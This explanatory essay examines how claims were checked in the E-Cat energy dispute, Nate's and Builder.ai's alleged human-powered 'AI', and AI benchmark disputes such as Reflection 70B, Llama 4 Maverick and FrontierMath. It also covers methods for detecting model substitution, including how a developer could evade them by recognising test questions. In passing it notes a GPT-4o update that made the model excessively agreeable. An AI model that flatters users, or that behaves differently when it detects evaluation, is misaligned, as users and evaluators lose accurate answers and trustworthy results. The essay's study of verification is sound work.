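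In February and March 2014 the same team ran another reactor for about a month in Lugano, Switzerland, and found coefficients of 3.2 and 3.6. In the *Lugano report* they inferred that nuclear reactions were taking place, but admitted that this was hard to reconcile with the absence of any radioactivity outside the reactor. Industrial Heat says that Rossi had significant control over this test, and that publications in 2015 identified errors that had inflated the result. A longer run reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how the surface radiates, because that skews every measurement in the same way.

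### The move to Florida

Industrial Heat had some evidence of its own by the time of the Lugano test. The plant reached its North Carolina building in August 2013, and Rossi worked there with its staff from about September to December. According to Industrial Heat, they never credibly reached a coefficient of performance of 4, and its staff found no measurable excess heat after he left.

This was the best evidence about the E-Cat so far because the buyer controlled the site, but it was less conclusive than the bent ruler. Industrial Heat couldn't tell whether the technology had failed, Rossi had withheld part of the recipe, or he was undermining the tests as he had with Hydro Fusion. When a buyer fails to reproduce a result, the inventor can always say the buyer made a mistake.

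The company did not disclose its doubts. In January 2014, it announced that it had acquired the rights to the E-Cat and wanted to make the technology widely available (Industrial Heat, 2014). Rossi alleged that the company raised about $50 million from the British Woodford funds on the basis of his invention. Industrial Heat admitted raising substantial sums from investors that included Woodford entities, but denied the rest of the allegation.

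In July 2014 Rossi proposed moving the plant to Florida, where he said a chemical manufacturer would rent it and use the steam. Industrial Heat, the buyer, had suggested a factory it had owned until recently, and Rossi called this "dramatically less convincing" than a real customer. Industrial Heat would have found a site it knew more convincing, but Rossi was thinking of the investors and visitors who would hear a paying customer praise the plant.

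Industrial Heat agreed, and later alleged that the customer was a sham. Rossi's lawyer had registered the customer company, JM Products, that June. Industrial Heat says that the lawyer and Rossi described it as a confidential subsidiary of Johnson Matthey, a large British company, and that someone posed as its director of engineering at a meeting. Rossi's complaint describes a customer in Miami that offered its building for the test and agreed to pay up to $1,000 a day for the energy.

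### A year of measurements

The plant ran in Doral, near Miami, from February 19, 2015, to February 15, 2016. Rossi operated it with two contractors paid by the buyer, Industrial Heat. One of them, Fulvio Fabiani, had worked with Rossi for years. Penon designed the measurements and wrote the final report. Industrial Heat says that it paid Penon too, but that Fabiani never handed over his raw data and that Penon wouldn't discuss his methods after he left Florida.

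In 2015 Industrial Heat hired an engineer, Joseph Murray, to lead its testing. Rossi refused to let him into the plant that July, although other visitors came fairly regularly. Murray did not get in until February 2016, when the test was ending or had just ended. JM Products' part of the building stayed closed, supposedly to protect a secret manufacturing process. Industrial Heat says that steam simply turned back into water there and returned to the plant, and that nothing else happened.

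That closed room mattered more than the sealed reactors, because anyone allowed to follow the steam pipe could have measured how much heat arrived at the other end without learning anything about the fuel.

Penon reported that the plant often produced more than 60 times the energy it consumed. An engineer calculates the heat from a boiler by multiplying the mass of water passing through it by the energy each kilogram gains. That energy gain depends heavily on whether the water leaves as steam. Heating a kilogram of water from, say, 60°C to 100°C takes about 170 kilojoules, and boiling it away takes roughly another 2,260. If the pipe carries hot water and the engineer counts it as steam, the calculated heat is about 14 times the actual heat.

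Rick Smith, a boiler engineer whom Industrial Heat hired for the lawsuit, concluded that this had probably happened and that hot water had been circulating. Correcting that mistake alone would reduce a coefficient of 60 to about 4, which would still be remarkable. If the plant was an ordinary heater, the flow of water must have been overstated too. Industrial Heat objected to the flow measurements, saying that Penon had used the wrong kind of meter for the incoming water and had no equipment to measure the flow of heated fluid coming out.

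According to a summary by the forum user DancingFool in *LENR Is Real*, Smith also calculated that the pumps could move only enough water for about 500 kilowatts, while Penon had reported nearly 900. Smith found that Fabiani's record for April 7, 2015, showed the plant's electricity use rising slowly and steadily, though the power was off all day. Industrial Heat pointed out that Rossi had mentioned on his blog days when parts of the plant were shut down, yet Penon's report showed no material drop in output on those days.

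Murray noticed a similar pattern in the figures, with the coefficient rising when the electricity supplied fell. Rossi's expert, Kaufui Wong, a professor of engineering at the University of Miami, replied that this follows from the formula, because dividing by a smaller number gives a larger one. His arithmetic is right if the output stays the same. But why a plant would produce the same heat with less power or fewer reactors needs explaining, and a faulty or invented output figure would easily explain it.

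### Where a megawatt could go

The plant was supposed to produce about a megawatt of heat, as much as about 670 portable electric heaters. Smith noted that a cooling tower able to remove that much heat is a cube about 12 feet on each side. If JM Products wasn't using the heat to make anything, the building should have been unbearably hot. This check was useful because it needed no access to Penon's instruments.

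Acland (2016), who followed the E-Cat online, asked Rossi that August where the heat had gone. Rossi answered that the customer had used it, and that a ventilation system not shown in Industrial Heat's photographs had removed any excess. In the lawsuit, his side relied on a heat exchanger, a set of pipes that would have passed the heat to air blown out of the building. Wong calculated that such a device could have removed a megawatt of heat if it existed as described to him, but conceded that without it the building would have been unsafe to work in. Smith inspected the site in March 2017 and concluded that there had been no heat exchanger on its upper floor. Because this was a year after the test, an empty floor would not have proved that the exchanger had never existed. But the heat had to go somewhere, and Rossi's side had offered no measurement of it leaving.

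The table lists the main E-Cat tests. The reactors differed in design, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and the North Carolina results come from Industrial Heat's own account.

| Test | Who ran it | Length | Coefficient reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' first tests, published 2013 | Levi and colleagues, on Rossi's reactors | Up to 116 hours | 5.6, and 2.6 or 2.9 |
| Ferrara, 2013 | Rossi, with Penon measuring | 23.5 hours | 10.85 |
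| North Carolina, from 2013 | Industrial Heat, at first with Rossi | Many months | Never a credible 4, later no measurable excess |
| Lugano, 2014 | The same scientists | About a month | 3.2 and 3.6 |
| Doral, 2015 to 2016 | Rossi, with Penon measuring | About a year | Often above 60 |

The highest figures came from the two tests that Rossi ran with Penon as referee, and the lowest came from the buyer's own building. The length of a test made no such difference. A year of readings from an unsuitable meter is as wrong as a day's, and it may be more persuasive, because people assume that somebody would have noticed an error. The professors' qualifications couldn't make up for a lack of control either. They knew how to use a thermal camera, but that didn't help them find out whether the inventor's reactor was drawing power that their meters didn't record. Industrial Heat could have asked Rossi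 to run his reactors in its own building, on its own meters, with some reactors secretly left empty. Like Horowitz's test, this would have let the inventor control only his machine.

### Rossi's case and the settlement

Penon delivered his report at the end of March 2016, and Leonardo demanded the $89 million. Industrial Heat refused, and Rossi sued on April 5. In a statement two days later, Industrial Heat (2016) said it had worked for more than three years to substantiate Rossi's results, "all without success".

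Rossi answered that the buyer had never meant to pay. Leonardo Corporation alleged that Darden had agreed to Penon's test plan, that Industrial Heat's own contractors had been in the plant throughout, and that the company had received regular results. Industrial Heat had also raised money on the invention and, in November 2014, applied for a patent based on it. These are fair points against Industrial Heat, which behaved for years like a company that believed in the E-Cat or wanted others to. But they don't show that the E-Cat worked, because a buyer can be mistaken or can want to keep its rights in case the invention turns out to be real.

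Before the trial, each side tried to exclude the other's experts. In *Rossi et al v. Darden et al*, Judge Cecilia Altonaga (2017) allowed Smith to testify because he had explained his reasoning from ordinary thermodynamics. She rejected the objection that he wasn't a nuclear expert. She excluded Wong's opinion about the coefficient because it was simple division that jurors could do themselves, but let him testify about the heat exchanger because whether it had existed was a question for the jury.

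The two sides settled in July 2017, after the jury trial had begun, so no court decided whether the plant had produced the heat that Penon reported.

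## Nate and Builder.ai: software said to be automated

Software customers can get exactly what a company promised while hidden people do the work that the company credits to a program. The E-Cat dispute, by contrast, was about whether the heat existed. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* calls passing off human work as automation "fauxtomation". An early example was the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player inside. Theranos made a similar substitution when it ran its tests on other makers' analysers.

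### Nate's one-tap checkout

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to spare online shoppers the trouble of checking out. A shopper who found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website would tap "buy" in Nate's app. The app would then choose the size, enter the address and card details and confirm the order, for a fee of $1. Saniger told investors that AI did all this.

On April 9, 2025, federal prosecutors in New York announced securities and wire fraud charges against Saniger, and the SEC sued him the same day. The SEC says Nate raised more than $42 million on false claims. Two venture capital funds invested $4 million each in the spring of 2020, and Nate sold about $34 million of shares in a second round that closed in June 2021. The slides for the first round described an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention". Saniger allegedly told one of the two funds that the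 average order took 10 seconds.

Saniger arranged for an employee of the other fund to try the app by buying something from an online retailer, and the purchase appeared to go through. The employee also asked him for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied on February 28, 2020, that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders by hand.

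Saniger hedged his figure of 93% to 97% in odd ways, saying that it applied to "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". His lawyers might argue that he was estimating what the technology could do, although the employee had asked about "today". The fund could have asked for a simple count instead, such as how many of the previous day's orders a person had worked on.

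The SEC alleges that little had changed by the second round. On June 11, 2021, an employee who worked on automation told Saniger in a message that the rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to an investor that month.

### The workers and the dashboard

The indictment alleges that hundreds of contractors, known as "purchasing assistants", completed the orders from a call centre in the Philippines, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a summary by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Nate had tried to automate the purchases by acquiring AI technology from another company and hiring data scientists to develop it, but the AI never consistently completed them.

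In the fall of 2021, Nate began using bots, simpler programs that work only on websites they have been set up for. Saniger had told investors that Nate didn't use bots, and his slides had warned that they "crash every time the merchant adds a new product to the site".

Nate's internal dashboard showed the automation rate. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and sometimes said the data was a "trade secret". The SEC says he also told the automation engineers not to report their progress to other employees. An investor who interviewed Nate's designers or marketing staff might therefore have heard a sincere but mistaken account of how the app worked.

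Nate's automation rate would have had little value as a trade secret. A competitor who learned that Nate automated 95% of its orders still would not have known how to do the same, and investors routinely see more sensitive figures in confidence.

Saniger also allegedly required engineers to stand by during product demonstrations to complete any test purchase by hand. He gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses to cover orders that investors placed later. According to Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025), a law firm's summary of the two cases, staff were told to process investors' orders first. An investor who chose the shop, the product and the day could therefore still have received better service than an ordinary customer.

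Journalists learned of the workers from people with inside knowledge of the company. The Information's *'AI' Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* (2022) reported that workers in the Philippines had entered the data for "a significant portion" of Nate's transactions in 2021. Orders sometimes went in hours after customers tapped the button. "A significant portion" is a weaker claim than the SEC's "essentially zero", but the two are compatible because the bots had taken over some orders by the end of 2021. Nate failed to raise another round after the article and closed in January 2023. Its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

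No trial has yet tested these allegations. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (December 2025) reported Saniger's plea. His $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's update from mid-2026, describes his case as the first about AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. It lists a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a November 5 conference, the next in the criminal case.

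### Builder.ai's revenue and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai sold websites and mobile apps to businesses that had no programmers of their own. It raised hundreds of millions of dollars and reached a valuation of $1.5 billion. Microsoft's investment in the company was announced in May 2023, according to TechCentral.ie. When Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, news outlets around the world reported that its AI, called Natasha, had really been 700 engineers in India.

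That story is probably false. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* draws on interviews with several former engineers at the company. They said that a team of about 15 had built a working code generator that sent requests to the commercial AI models GPT and Claude and tested the code that came back. The Financial Times traced the rumour to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer then shared it with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn.

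The former engineers have a reason to defend the product, because they fear the story will hurt their careers. But their account is detailed, and The Pragmatic Engineer had repeated the rumour a week earlier and had to correct it.

Builder.ai did use between 500 and 1,000 outside developers, in India and several other countries, to build its customers' apps, which may have started the rumour. But it had advertised them, introducing Natasha in 2021 as an assistant that worked with a "network of geeks". Customers therefore had reason to know that people were involved. Nate's investors, by contrast, allegedly heard that people stepped in only for rare exceptions. The engineers' account doesn't establish how much of a typical customer's app the AI wrote.

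The evidence of a problem with Builder.ai's revenue is much stronger. While seeking an emergency loan in 2024, the company told lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit to expect sales of $220 million that year. The actual figure was about $50 million, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). The Financial Times, as quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that Builder.ai also cut its 2023 sales figure from $180 million to roughly $45 million in provisional accounts given to the auditor. These reports rely on unnamed people, and a restatement doesn't by itself prove fraud.

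Builder.ai's founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, lost his job as chief executive in early 2025 as investors began to suspect that the company's figures were inflated, according to Bloomberg's *'Entrepreneur of the Year' Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025). Viola, which had lent Builder.ai $50 million, seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving Builder.ai unable to pay its staff, Storyboard18 reported.

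The lenders had a sales forecast and the auditor had accounts, but these financial documents could not have shown whether Natasha wrote code. An auditor can check sales against contracts and bank receipts without opening the product. It is unclear how Microsoft examined the technology before investing, but its investment reassured others, including people inside Builder.ai. Engineers there told The Pragmatic Engineer that they had seen no warning signs, and one said he had trusted Duggal partly because the accounting firm Ernst & Young had given him an entrepreneurship award.

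### Why trying the product is not enough

A hidden worker can do the task better than the software would. Suppose genuine AI would complete a test purchase 95% of the time, and a person at a call centre 98%. A successful purchase then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so an investor who started with a 20% belief that the app was automated should lower it to 19.5%. A hundred successful purchases would be no better evidence of automation, because a competent worker would complete nearly all of them.

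The blind test that would have caught a fake blood analyser fails here, because a worker in the Philippines can buy a pair of shoes correctly even from an obscure shop. The purchase is genuine, and only the description of who or what made it is false. The same problem arises when users can't tell which AI model answered their question.

Whether software or a person filled in the form mattered to Nate's investors, because they were paying for a business that could grow without hiring more people. At $6 an hour and 20 orders an hour, a worker adds 30 cents to the cost of each order. A $1 fee covers that, but if orders grew from 10,000 a month to a million, the monthly wage bill would rise from $3,000 to $300,000. Shoppers might also object to a stranger typing in their card details. Young companies often do a job by hand at first, to find out whether customers want it before they pay to automate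 it, and this is fair if investors know.

### Checks that could find the workers

A checker needs to measure something that people and software do differently, and speed is the easiest to measure. If Nate had automated 97% of its orders at about 10 seconds each, around 97 of 100 ordinary orders would have gone through that quickly, compared with hardly any if the rate was zero. The checker should time each order by the retailer's confirmation email, since the app could display a success message while a worker was still entering the order. The orders also have to come from accounts that the company can't connect to an investor, because putting investors on a VIP list would distort the result.

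An order completed in 10 seconds would rule out a human worker but not a bot. To rule out bots too, the checker could order from small shops that the app had probably never dealt with, where a worker could still place the order but a bot would fail. A quick order from an unfamiliar shop would therefore be good evidence for the kind of AI that Saniger described.

The checker could set up a small online shop and order from it through the app. The shop's server would record where the visitor connected from, how long it spent on each page and how quickly it filled in the form. The checker would then control the object of the test, as Horowitz did with his ruler, without needing access to the company's software.

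Heavy use also reveals when people are doing the work, because a call centre has a limited number of workers. If 30 are on shift and each order takes three minutes, they can complete 10 orders a minute. A sudden batch of 200 would take them 20 minutes, while software could handle many of the orders at the same time. At $50 each, the orders would cost $10,000, some of it refundable, which is a small amount for a fund about to invest $4 million. The company must not know when the batch is coming, or it can call in extra staff.

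Something similar happened at Nate in late 2021, when it offered new customers $50 to spend and orders surged. Prosecutors say Saniger ordered the bots that fall, as the holiday season approached.

The remaining checks need the company's cooperation:

| Check | Access needed | How hidden workers could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Timing ordinary orders | Customer accounts with no link to the investor | The company gives some accounts priority |
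| Ordering from the checker's own shop | A customer account and a simple website | Workers disguise their location and paste in prepared details |
| Unannounced heavy use | Many customer accounts and some money | Many workers happen to be on shift |
| Cost per order | Detailed accounts, including payments to contractors | The company records their wages as customer support or research |
| Staffing records | Contracts, invoices and shift rosters from outsourcing firms | The company says the workers do something else |
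| Server logs | Permission to read records on the company's internal systems | The company alters the logs or shows only some of them |

A list of Nate's employees would not have revealed the alleged purchasing assistants, because they were contractors. The company had nearly 150 employees in mid-2022, according to The Information's *Coatue-Backed Shopping Startup Lays Off 20% of Staff*. Finding the contractors would not have proved deception, since AI companies hire many people to label training data. After the 2022 article, Saniger allegedly said that Nate used people for labelling, payment risks and a few difficult purchases. Shift rosters could help to test such an explanation, because people who place orders have to work when customers are shopping, while labelling can happen at any hour.

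Server logs are the most direct evidence, because they can show whether a program or a logged-in worker carried out each step. A checker should place some orders as an ordinary customer, then ask to see the logs for those orders while sitting beside an engineer, so that the company has little time to falsify them. Builder.ai kept detailed records of this kind on its outside developers. Its programming software verified their faces and flagged people who billed for eight hours but had worked fewer. An investor who wanted to know how much of an app Natasha had written could have asked for those records and the history of changes to the code.

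## AI benchmark scores that released models did not match

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI models, with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A tester without a copy of the model reaches it through an API, which sends questions to the developer's computers and returns the replies.

The replies carry a model's name, but the tester can't see what produced them, just as Nate's investors couldn't see who had placed an order. Some developers avoid this problem by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. Three times in 2024 and 2025, outsiders got worse results from a released model than its developer had announced.

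### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called "the world's top open-source model". He said he had made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta gives away. The extra training was supposed to teach the model to check its first answer and correct it before replying. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported his scores as he gave them. It later said it had lacked the time and resources to run its own tests, according to a reprint by OODA Loop.

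Shumer had published the model's weights, so anyone could test it without his permission. Within two days Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had run the public version on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The model scored the same as Llama 3 70B, an older model, and well below Llama 3.1 70B, which Shumer said he had improved, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024).

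Shumer answered that the upload had gone wrong and that his own copy worked better. He then gave a few testers access to that copy through a private API. Artificial Analysis saw "impressive performance but not to the level of the initial claims", but added that it couldn't verify what it had tested. It also asked why Shumer had published a different version from the one behind the API. He uploaded new weights, but The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reported that these also did much worse than the private API.

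The good scores showed that the API was serving a model that was good at exams. They would have been about as likely if that model was another company's, so they were hardly evidence about Reflection 70B. Theranos's visitors had similarly received accurate blood results without knowing which machine had produced them.

Users suspected that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic. Some of the model's replies identified it as Claude, and others left out the word "Claude", as if a filter were removing it. In *Report*, a discussion that gileneo opened on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, users also cited the hidden instructions they had got the model to reveal and the way it divided up text.

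A model's statement about its own identity is weak evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a hidden instruction such as "You are model XX" usually makes a model give a false name. A model can also learn a wrong name without anyone intending it, by training on text that another model wrote. The way a model divides text into short pieces for processing is stronger evidence, because each family of models does this differently. Training a Llama model on Claude's writing might teach it to call itself Claude, but wouldn't normally change how it divides text.

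Sahil Chaudhary, founder of Glaive AI, gave the fullest explanation about a month later. Glaive had supplied the training data and run the private API, and Shumer had a small investment in the company. Chaudhary said a bug in the scoring code had inflated some results, and he published new weights, the data and the code, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024).

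| Benchmark | What it tests | Announced in September | Revised in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | Schoolroom word problems | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.1% | 87.6% |

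The bug plausibly explains the drop in the two mathematics scores, and a developer who only wanted to protect his reputation would have had little reason to publish the code that contained it. But the bug doesn't explain why the API had behaved like Claude. Chaudhary denied that he had ever passed questions to Claude or filtered words, and said that some of the odd behaviour could be reproduced. A Reddit user objected that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model to behave that way. The October files therefore can't show which model was answering in September.

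Deception is possible but unproven. The two men admitted carelessness. Chaudhary said they hadn't checked that people could download and run the model, and Shumer conceded that it "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, where a model 100 points ahead of another beats it about 64% of the time.

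In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a score that put Maverick second in the ranking. People could not download that experimental version. It wrote longer answers with more formatting and a lot of emoticons, and it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena then added the public version, which came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

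The fall from second to 32nd exaggerates the gap, because many models in the ranking have nearly equal scores. Some older models ranked above well-regarded newer ones. Still, anyone who chose Maverick for its ranking got a different model from the one that earned it.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid a customised version, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. The label was accurate, like Nikola's caption about a truck "in motion", but readers could not tell from it that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to please voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and said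 it would tighten its rules.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said people were getting mixed results with Llama 4 because the companies hosting it needed a few days to set it up properly, and he denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. Set-up does affect results. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Artificial Analysis later found different scores for a single open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, depending on which company hosted it. Scores also depend on which answer formats the tester accepts. When Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", its overall score for Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50. Honest testers can get different results for these reasons, but differences in set-up and scoring can't explain the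 LMArena result, because Meta had entered a different version of the model from the one it released.

This looks like selective reporting. The experimental model won those votes, but Meta reported them as if they described the product. Meta may have done this beyond LMArena. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, also wrote that Meta had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

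### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed LMArena data covering two million contests and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those in the separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had tested ten. LMArena didn't require developers to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

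A company that tests many versions of a model and reports only the best score gains an advantage from luck alone. Suppose it enters 27 identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each copy's score by about 10 points. On average, the best copy will score about 20 points too high. An observer who sees only that score and doesn't know about the other 26 can't correct for this.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

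LMArena's *Our Response* disputed much of the paper. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point difference was within ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer exploits that noise by publishing only the best score. LMArena's better reply was that the effect is small. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in after release.

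The largest estimates in "The Leaderboard Illusion" had weaker support than its experimental results. The paper put the gain from testing several versions of a model and publishing the best score at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures came from a simulation in which the authors chose how much the versions differed, which LMArena criticized. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes in LMArena's ranking. LMArena said that its policy, public since March 2024, let every developer test as many versions as LMArena had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

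Fresh votes remove the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of a real preference among LMArena's voters. If one of 27 versions writes in a style that voters like, it will keep winning after release. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if a buyer cares about voters' taste, but Maverick's fall under style adjustment suggests that this taste can be partly about formatting. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's public replies didn't address the incentive to enter dozens of models and not disclose the ones that lose.

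### FrontierMath and o3

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. The problems were new, so a model couldn't have found the answers on the internet. That December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

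OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, when it disclosed the funding in its paper. It didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them until January 2025, after a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement. Many of the mathematicians wrote their problems without knowing that OpenAI was involved.

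A developer that can see a benchmark's problems can train its model on them or use them to decide which of several versions to release. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development. Outsiders couldn't check either statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu as saying the organization should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

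When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, below the highest figure OpenAI had reported in December. The gap has several innocent explanations. OpenAI had said in December that it reached that figure by letting the model use a great deal of computing power. The released o3 was a different version, tuned for speed and everyday use, and Epoch tested it on a newer set of problems.

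The same model can score much higher when it is given more computing power. If it has a one in ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The real gain is smaller, because the model then has to recognise which of its answers is right. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power the developer allowed, and a customer who pays for less should expect a lower score.

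The low score is also mild evidence against the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath answers. If it had, the released version would probably have remembered many of them and scored above 10%. OpenAI can fairly be criticised for keeping quiet about its funding of the benchmark and for publicising a result that its customers couldn't get, but there is no good evidence that it faked the result.

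### Checking which model is behind the name

An evaluator who tests a model for dangers before release needs to know that the public will get the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a model's name can't establish this. The name refers to a service made up of weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings and hardware, and the developer can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that the company withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a researcher who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell from the name whether the findings still applied.

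OpenAI used to attach to some replies a code meant to identify the set-up that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same question to six OpenAI model names for two months in 2026 and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. The codes kept changing even for names that include a date, which testers treat as fixed versions. OpenAI doesn't publish what the codes mean, and some of the changes may have been harmless, such as a switch to different hardware. But testers couldn't tell harmless changes from important ones, and OpenAI is now retiring the code.

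Testers can easily check downloadable weights by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and comparing it with the hash of the published file. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) extends the idea to a running service. The developer declares a list of components, including the model, its hidden instructions and its tools, with a hash for each, and the tester compares it with a list taken from the live system. This finds a changed component even when the answers look just as good. But if the developer produces both lists, the tester still relies on the developer's honesty.

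Special hardware could reduce that reliance by running the model in a sealed part of the chip and signing each reply with a code tied to the exact weights and settings, so a later change would show. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, this would need the developer's cooperation and a lot of infrastructure that doesn't yet exist for AI. Today's commercial testing services don't offer much of a substitute either. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at three vendors that produce reports on model tests and found that none signs the results cryptographically.

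Testers can identify a model without the developer's help by asking questions that different models answer in recognisably different ways. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that uses obscure facts at the edge of what a particular model knows. In trials on 16 services, it caught all 155 substitutions without a false alarm. The method then flagged seven of 28 services (25%) run by resellers, companies that sell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that about 46% of the reseller connections it examined failed an identity check.

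These figures are about resellers, who can save money by supplying a cheaper model, and they don't suggest that the big developers do the same. They show that an ordinary benchmark reveals little about which model a reseller is supplying. One reseller was apparently supplying a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, under the name GPT-4o-mini. The two score almost the same on GPQA, 43% and 45%, so a tester using only that exam would probably have missed the substitution. On a harder mathematics exam, the real model scored 14% and the substitute 3%.

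A developer could cheat on such a test by learning to recognise its questions and answering them with the old model. Testers would need to keep the questions secret and make them look like normal traffic, sent from accounts with no visible link to one another. An investor would have needed similar precautions to detect Nate's use of human workers.

### What testers ask for now

Arena has tightened its rules since Maverick. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) requires a developer that wants a score listed at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must make the model public within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If Arena finds that the two versions differ, it removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public one.

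Written confirmation is still only a promise, and the rules don't set out how Arena would detect a difference between the tested and released models. But a developer in Meta's position could no longer claim to have misunderstood the policy.

Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it comes from votes cast before release, until the public model has received enough new votes. The new votes correct for the luck involved in picking the best of many versions. Developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena shares the results of unreleased models only with the developer, so the public doesn't learn how many versions failed. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit developers to perhaps three versions at a time.

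There is less agreement on how to handle secret questions. For FrontierMath, Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI and compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. With only 50 problems, a model whose true success rate is 25% could easily score from about 13% to 37%, so the comparison would reveal heavy cheating but not a slight advantage. OpenAI would still see the 50 questions and could have its own mathematicians solve them.

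Arena's visitors keep writing new questions, so memorising answers is much less useful. But Arena states in its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that it shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data and more than doubled its win rate on a related automated test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the automated test has only 500 questions and no human voters, so the result may not carry over to its own ranking.

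Epoch promised in 2025 to tell contributors and the public from the outset who was funding a benchmark and who could see the test problems. Readers can then consider this when judging a score, but developers can still fund benchmarks that will be used to test their own models.

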